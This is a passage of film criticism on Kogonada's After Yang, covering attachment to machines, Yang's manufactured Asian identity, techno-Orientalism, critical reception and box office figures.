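Jake's refusal of a newer model is similar. In both cases, the owner values a particular machine and won't accept another that does the same job. This attachment is good evidence of what the owner feels but poor evidence that the machine feels anything, because people love their Roombas and hardly anyone thinks a Roomba has an inner life. Jake's grief would be just as sincere if Yang had felt nothing. A lack of attachment is equally poor evidence, so the woman who sent Yang back after five days did not show that he had no inner life.

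Attachment can still create duties. Mika's love for Yang is a reason not to recycle him without asking her, just as someone's love for a dead parent's watch is a reason not to melt it down. But this duty is owed to Mika and, unlike a duty to Yang, would disappear if she stopped caring.

Matarić also said that people had already bullied robots, and that others had stopped to rescue robots in distress. She said machines that are "other" "can bring out the best in us—and the worst". Kogonada had just said he was interested in what gives dignity to other groups of beings. Her examples are about people's character, and kicking a robot may reflect badly on someone even if the robot can't suffer.

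She was not much worried about an AI takeover, and mentioned well-intentioned systems for autistic children and people with Alzheimer's disease. She laughed at worries about privacy, saying that people have already given it up. But she did worry about which special interests might be behind the programming, manufacture and distribution of such devices. Yang's story partly supports this worry. His maker hid a recorder in him and denied that it existed, and a company whose customers love its products can charge them a great deal for a repair. Her dismissal of privacy fits less well with that worry, since anyone who wanted to influence a family would want to know what happens in its home.

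When someone asked how close real machines were to Yang, Matarić laughed and said, "Not close at all!" She explained that engineers could make things that looked realistic, as long as nobody tried to have a deep interaction with them. She added that people generally prefer robots that look less human, because a plainly artificial design matches what the machine can do. She spoke seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and her judgement is now dated, especially on interaction, since chatbots can sustain long conversations on almost any topic.

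Kogonada's remarks about being "on" also date from early 2022, and they concern a fictional android, not any real system. His next film with a talking machine was *A Big Bold Beautiful Journey*, in which a GPS speaks to its passengers. In TheWrap's *How Anime Influenced Kogonada's 'A Big Bold Beautiful Journey'* (2025), he traced that idea to the anime he had been watching with his youngest son. NYC Film Spotlight listed a screening of *After Yang* for 7 November 2026 at the Museum of the Moving Image in New York, with Kogonada and the director Noam Argov attending. In interviews about *Zi* that autumn, he returned to an older preoccupation, displacement, which he called "the dominant feeling of the modern world" in *Kogonada* (Daniels, 2026).

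## Yang's Asian identity and the film's place in fiction about AI

Jake bought Yang from a reseller called Second Siblings. When he goes looking for the shop, he finds an aquarium in its place and tells the aquarium's owner that the old shop sold big brothers and sisters to families who had adopted from China. Its customers were parents like Jake and Kyra, who are drawn to Asian culture but, as Chang (2023) points out in *After Yang, Comes Asian Futurity?*, speak no Mandarin. Chang connects the shop to a real market. China sent about 152,000 children abroad for adoption between 1992 and 2018, and roughly two-thirds went to the United States.

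Visible Magazine describes Yang as a "racial mirror", meaning someone of the same race in whom an adopted child can see herself. He seems to be Mika's only Asian company. Her parents bought him to be her brother. They could instead have looked for Chinese friends or neighbours, though that would have taken time and been somewhat awkward.

Yang does only part of his job, and Jake complains that he gives Mika "Chinese fun facts" but has not taught her Mandarin. Chang guesses that Yang may have deleted Mandarin to make room for new memories, which would make him rather like an adoptee who has lost the language.

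### The construct of Asianness

Kogonada told Turner that it took him a moment to realise that Yang is not Asian but a "manufactured version of Asianness", an idea of being Asian that other people have assembled. Weinstein, who is not Asian, had left this side of the story largely unexplored. Kogonada was surprised to recognise himself in it. He said that people who live far from the country their family came from have to work out what being Asian means, partly from borrowed perceptions, and also have to deal with how others see them. They can end up feeling "not Asian enough". He told The Playlist that he wanted to give this struggle more room than hostility from outside.

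The likeness is limited, because Kogonada eventually got his Korean parents to tell him about their lives before he was born, but Yang has nobody to ask.

Jake learns from Ada that Yang used to wonder what makes someone Asian. That covers at least three separate questions:

- Does Yang look Asian?
- Does he have any link to China's past?
- Who decided which facts about China he would know?

Yang's appearance is the part of his Asian identity that is easy to explain, because the manufacturer gave him a Chinese face and people respond to it. Chang describes a bulletin board in Russ's shop with a "Yellow Peril" poster, a newspaper article about American and Chinese naval forces clashing in the Pacific, and an American flag with the words "There ain't no yellow in the red white and blue". Someone who pins these up probably doesn't care whether Yang has Chinese ancestors.

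Yang has no family link to China and had no childhood there, which is why he wished for a real memory of tea in China. He has a long past, but he spent it in the households that bought him. Mika has the family link, though she is growing up with almost no contact with the country.

A company presumably chose Yang's fun facts with customers like Jake in mind. A fun fact can be true and still give a poor picture of a country if someone picked it to amuse a child and reassure her parents. No one in the family wonders who compiled Yang's knowledge or what they left out.

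Critics disagree about how well Kogonada handles all this. The Harvard Crimson reviewer thinks the film is about whether culture can be programmed, and finds "painful blatancy" in the line "What makes someone Asian?" The BFI reviewer has almost the opposite complaint, that the film never addresses Yang's question "Am I really Chinese?" Both complaints are partly fair, since the characters state the problem aloud and then do little with it. Kogonada does deal with Yang's missing past in the conversation about tea, but he neglects the company's choice of facts for Yang.

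### The grafted branch

Yang's talk with Mika about adoption best shows how these questions differ. Some children at school have told her that Jake and Kyra are not her "real parents". Yang takes her to an orchard and shows her a branch grafted from another tree. In dialogue quoted in TheWrap's *On ‘After Yang’*, he tells her, "You're connected to Mom and Dad, just like this branch", and says that she is part of the family tree "for real". Mika answers at once, "Then, so are you." Chang notes that Yang smiles but does not reply.

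The comparison suits Mika well because a grafted branch takes water from its new tree but still bears its own kind of fruit, just as she can belong to Jake and Kyra and still be Chinese. It suits Yang less well because he was never cut from another tree. If he belongs to the family, it is because of what he has done since joining it, and Mika seems to think that is enough.

Yang's face matters in the scene too. He looks like Mika, and he is telling her that she belongs with two parents who do not. Jake could have used the same branch and the same words, but the reassurance would not have come from someone who looks like her.

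According to Mediaversity Reviews' *After Yang* (2022), Yang presents grafting as a Chinese invention. This is probably one of the facts about China he came with, but he uses it to answer something that hurt Mika that week. The company may have chosen the fact without planning how he would use it. A sceptic could reply that a firm selling companions to adoptive families would certainly prepare a speech about adoption, and nothing in the scene rules this out. But even a prepared speech would not have covered what Yang should do when Mika included him in it.

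TheWrap points out that Kogonada juxtaposes the orchard with a shot of Yang lying inert on a repairman's table. Right after Mika accepts him as a relative, the film shows him as an opened-up product.

While promoting *Zi* in the autumn of 2026, Kogonada told Daniels that people carry displacement whether they belong to a diaspora or to a post-colonial society. He told Seattle Movies Daily that his main experience of the world is one of otherness, "not just as an immigrant or as an Asian American", because "as moderns, we all feel dislocated". He had said much the same to Turner about *After Yang*. This view helps explain why Jake, who has lost his love of tea and sells it anyway, seems nearly as adrift as Yang. But it also blurs a difference that the film keeps, since Jake may feel out of place in the modern world but Russ's flag is not aimed at him.

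### The hollow Asian robot

The media theorists David Morley and Kevin Robins coined the term *techno-Orientalism* in *Spaces of Identity* (1995), after Western anxiety about Japan's economy had spread into popular culture (Zhang, *Art and Chinamaxxing*, 2026). The term describes the habit in Western fiction of picturing Asia as the technological future and Asians as machine-like. *Asian Roboticism* (2020) describes the resulting stereotype of Asians as "passive, stoic cogs" who copy others and toil.

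The stereotype is older than robots. Chang draws on a history by Long T. Bui, who found that American workers in the nineteenth century described Chinese labourers as unnatural and machine-like, a threat similar to the new factory equipment. Congress passed the Chinese Exclusion Act in 1882. A century later, Japanese cars and electronics revived the fear, and films such as *Blade Runner* (1982) expressed it visually by showing a ruined Los Angeles full of neon signs in Asian scripts. Zhang adds that many films of this kind treat white robots as people while using Asian humans as scenery.

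Yang, an android with a Chinese face who is sold to serve an American family, fits the pattern uncomfortably well. Jane Hu made this connection in a March 2022 New Yorker essay titled "Where the Future Is Asian, and the Asians Are Robots". Synapsis quotes her comparison of Yang to "a live-in caretaker" and her remark that the eeriest thing about this future is that it feels "pretty much already here". Together, these points make a serious objection, because families already pay other people to look after their children, often without learning much about them, and Yang could be a politer version of that arrangement.

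Anna Maitland (2023), in *Subverting Techno-Orientalism and Yellow Peril*, gives a more detailed case. Maitland credits Kogonada with giving his Asian robot complex feelings, but argues that he keeps too much of the tradition:

- The premise is still an Asian robot.
- The plot follows a white man, whose recognition Yang seems to need before he counts as a person.
- Mika and Yang are the only Chinese characters in a film about Chinese identity.
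- The film mixes Chinese and Japanese culture, as if they were interchangeable.
- A past conflict between America and China makes China the aggressor.

The usual reply is that Yang has a history and loves of his own. He outlived his first family, he had known another Ada, and he made a friend nobody had chosen for him. Synapsis adds that Kogonada is concerned with healing a body, not with a technological takeover. The headline of Leo Kim's interview with him for Polygon calls the film an intentional subversion of the "hollow Asian" trope. The headline is fair about hollowness, because the film gives Yang more curiosity than either parent, whatever one concludes about his consciousness, and the BFI reviewer finds Kyra the robotic one.

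The setting is also a partial answer to the charge. In *Random Accessed Memories* (2022), Alison Willmore writes that Western filmmakers have borrowed the look of Asian cities to suggest societies that had lost their souls and were growing more callous and crowded. She calls *After Yang*, with its sunlight and natural textures, the inverse of those cities. Chang notices that Kogonada puts leaves in front of the large buildings and rarely uses establishing shots, so that a viewer can't map the place or imagine an invader crossing it. Kogonada told Turner that for science fiction writers outside Asian culture, its style is "in a way" decor. He admitted that his film has some of this decor too, but said that for him it suggests displaced people's struggle to make sense of who they are.

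The film's good intentions don't fully answer criticism of its decor. Slant Magazine's *After Yang Review* notes a widespread East Asian influence on clothes and interiors, and presumes that China's rise explains it. Yet Mika, who lives surrounded by this style, has hardly anyone Chinese to talk to. Turner's earlier complaint about films that use East Asian style but include few Asian people still partly applies to *After Yang*. The mixture of cultures was also deliberate, since Kogonada has named Japan, Korea and India as influences on the costumes, though Maitland supposes it was inadvertent. One possible defence is that a construct of Asianness would mix cultures in this way. But the film gives no sign that the mixture bothers anyone, and a viewer could easily take it for good taste.

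Some of Maitland's other points are weaker. Mika's name comes from Weinstein's story, though Maitland counts it as Japanese and therefore as part of the muddle. The newspaper on Russ's wall reports a clash between two navies without blaming China for starting it in the headline. Maitland also takes the film's release during the pandemic as a sign that Kogonada wanted to answer the anti-Asian talk of that time. Filming began in May 2019, months before Covid-19 emerged, so at most he could have responded to such talk in the editing.

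Jake's place at the centre is harder to excuse. Yang's recordings are shot from his point of view, which the older films seldom did for an Asian character, but the audience sees them because Jake puts on the glasses. A version that followed Mika, as Maitland would prefer, might have spent more time on what she and Yang had in common. But it would have lost the story Kogonada wanted to tell, about a man who grieves late because he was not paying attention.

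Pointing to Yang's inner life does least to answer the objection to his service. Chang, who largely defends the film, thinks Yang is polite, soft-spoken and obedient because his makers programmed him to match what Western customers expect of an Asian. If so, the charm that makes viewers fond of him is part of the stereotype. His rich inner life doesn't make him any less a servant, and it arguably makes keeping him worse than owning an appliance.

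Deep Focus Review also objects that Yang fills the role of the "inscrutable Asian man". Kogonada adds to the problem by leaving open how much Yang feels. Chang answers with an idea from the scholar Vivian L. Huang, who treats inscrutability as a way for people to protect part of their lives for themselves and each other. If so, Jake can open Yang's archive and still not possess him. The idea fits Ada's visits, which Yang kept from the family, better than it fits his manner around the house, which he may not have chosen. Still, Yang's memories contradict the old stereotype that a calm face hides either nothing or a threat, because Jake finds in them a porch, some trees and his own daughter.

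### The threatening machine

Fiction about AI has long relied on machines that turn on their makers. Even sympathetic stories tend to be cruel. The A.V. Club compares *After Yang* with Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001), in which a mother abandons a robot boy in a forest because she fears he will endanger her human son. Nobody in Kogonada's film fears Yang in that way. Russ suspects him of spying, but for the company, and the hidden recorder turns out to be the company's secret rather than part of a plot by Yang.

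TheWrap argues that the film's main achievement is its interest in Yang for his own sake, since most AI films use the machine to ask what it means to be human. When Jake asks Yang whether he is happy, Yang answers, "I don't know if that's the question for me." TheWrap suggests other questions for future films to explore, such as what it means to simulate a cultural identity one has never experienced. Collider called After Yang "the best movie about A.I. in years". IndieWire ranked it ninth on its 2023 list of the best science fiction films of the century. In that list, Christian Zilko wrote that the seeming inevitability of AI had created a need for more empathetic art about it.

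Empathy for the machine can distract from the people who sell it. Richard Brody wrote in The New Yorker that the characters live in a "soft techno-fascism of petty pleasures and alluring surfaces". He added that Kogonada "boldly, slyly" makes it appealing, which sounds as much like admiration as complaint, since "slyly" implies that the effect is deliberate.

Several details support Brody, though "fascism" is a strong word for a world shown mostly through one family's errands. The law stops owners from looking inside the androids they have bought. Jake has lost most of his customers to instant "tea crystals". The opening dance, which the BFI reviewer enjoyed for its "joyous, silly verve", is also a contest in which households across the network copy the same moves at home. Kogonada thinks of the dance as a family ritual and wrote it to show the four of them in sync. Brody's phrase fits it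 just as well, and the scene is better for allowing both readings.

Christ and Pop Culture's *Kogonada’s After Yang Imagines a Way Beyond Tech Consumerism* describes the film as criticizing a society where people are tempted to treat everything as disposable, and as offering a way out of that habit. Jake does learn not to throw Yang away, but only privately. He never confronts Brothers & Sisters about the recorder, and as far as anyone knows the company goes on selling brothers. The BFI reviewer's charge of "retreat" is most convincing here. The reviewer also applies it to the film's treatment of clones, which could have led to a harder film about souls and bodies but gives way to "fuzzier, more general musings on love and life". A harder film would probably have needed more argument and less time with the clips, which are what most admirers remember.

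### Reception and later use

On Rotten Tomatoes, 89 per cent of 238 reviews of After Yang are positive, with an average rating of 7.9 out of 10. Its weighted average on Metacritic is 78 out of 100, based on 44 critics. In 2024 Rolling Stone ranked it 105th on its list of the 150 best science fiction films of all time.

The Numbers' *After Yang (2022)* lists a worldwide box office of $492,738, while other published totals are $672,154 and $729,254. The first two totals include only the opening weekend's $46,872 for America, so they probably leave out some later ticket sales. In January 2023 The Numbers listed $317,329 for South Korea, nearly two-thirds of its worldwide total at the time. Estimates of the budget range from $9 million to $20 million, so the film earned back very little of it in cinemas, whichever figures are used.

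People have since used the film to discuss real AI, as Matarić did with Kogonada in April 2022. The class blog post *yangs matter too*, from March 2024, praises the film's optimism and responds to gloomier news about AI by noting that humans are in charge of the programming, at least until someone builds an artificial general intelligence. This is less comforting than it sounds, because the humans in charge of Yang's programming hid a recorder in him.

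Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) pairs naturally with the film. The Los Angeles Review of Books essay *Ask Not What Your Robot Can Do for You* describes the novel as being about AI friends for children in a dystopian future. Kogonada was filming two years before it came out, so the film did not borrow from it. The same essay reports a visit to LOVOT, a Japanese company that makes small wheeled robots whose one purpose is "to be loved by you". The essayist arrived sceptical and fell "a little bit in love" with one. In the film, Second Siblings offered parents something more ambitious, a brother who would also give their child a heritage, though Mika seems to have cared much more about having a brother than about the heritage.
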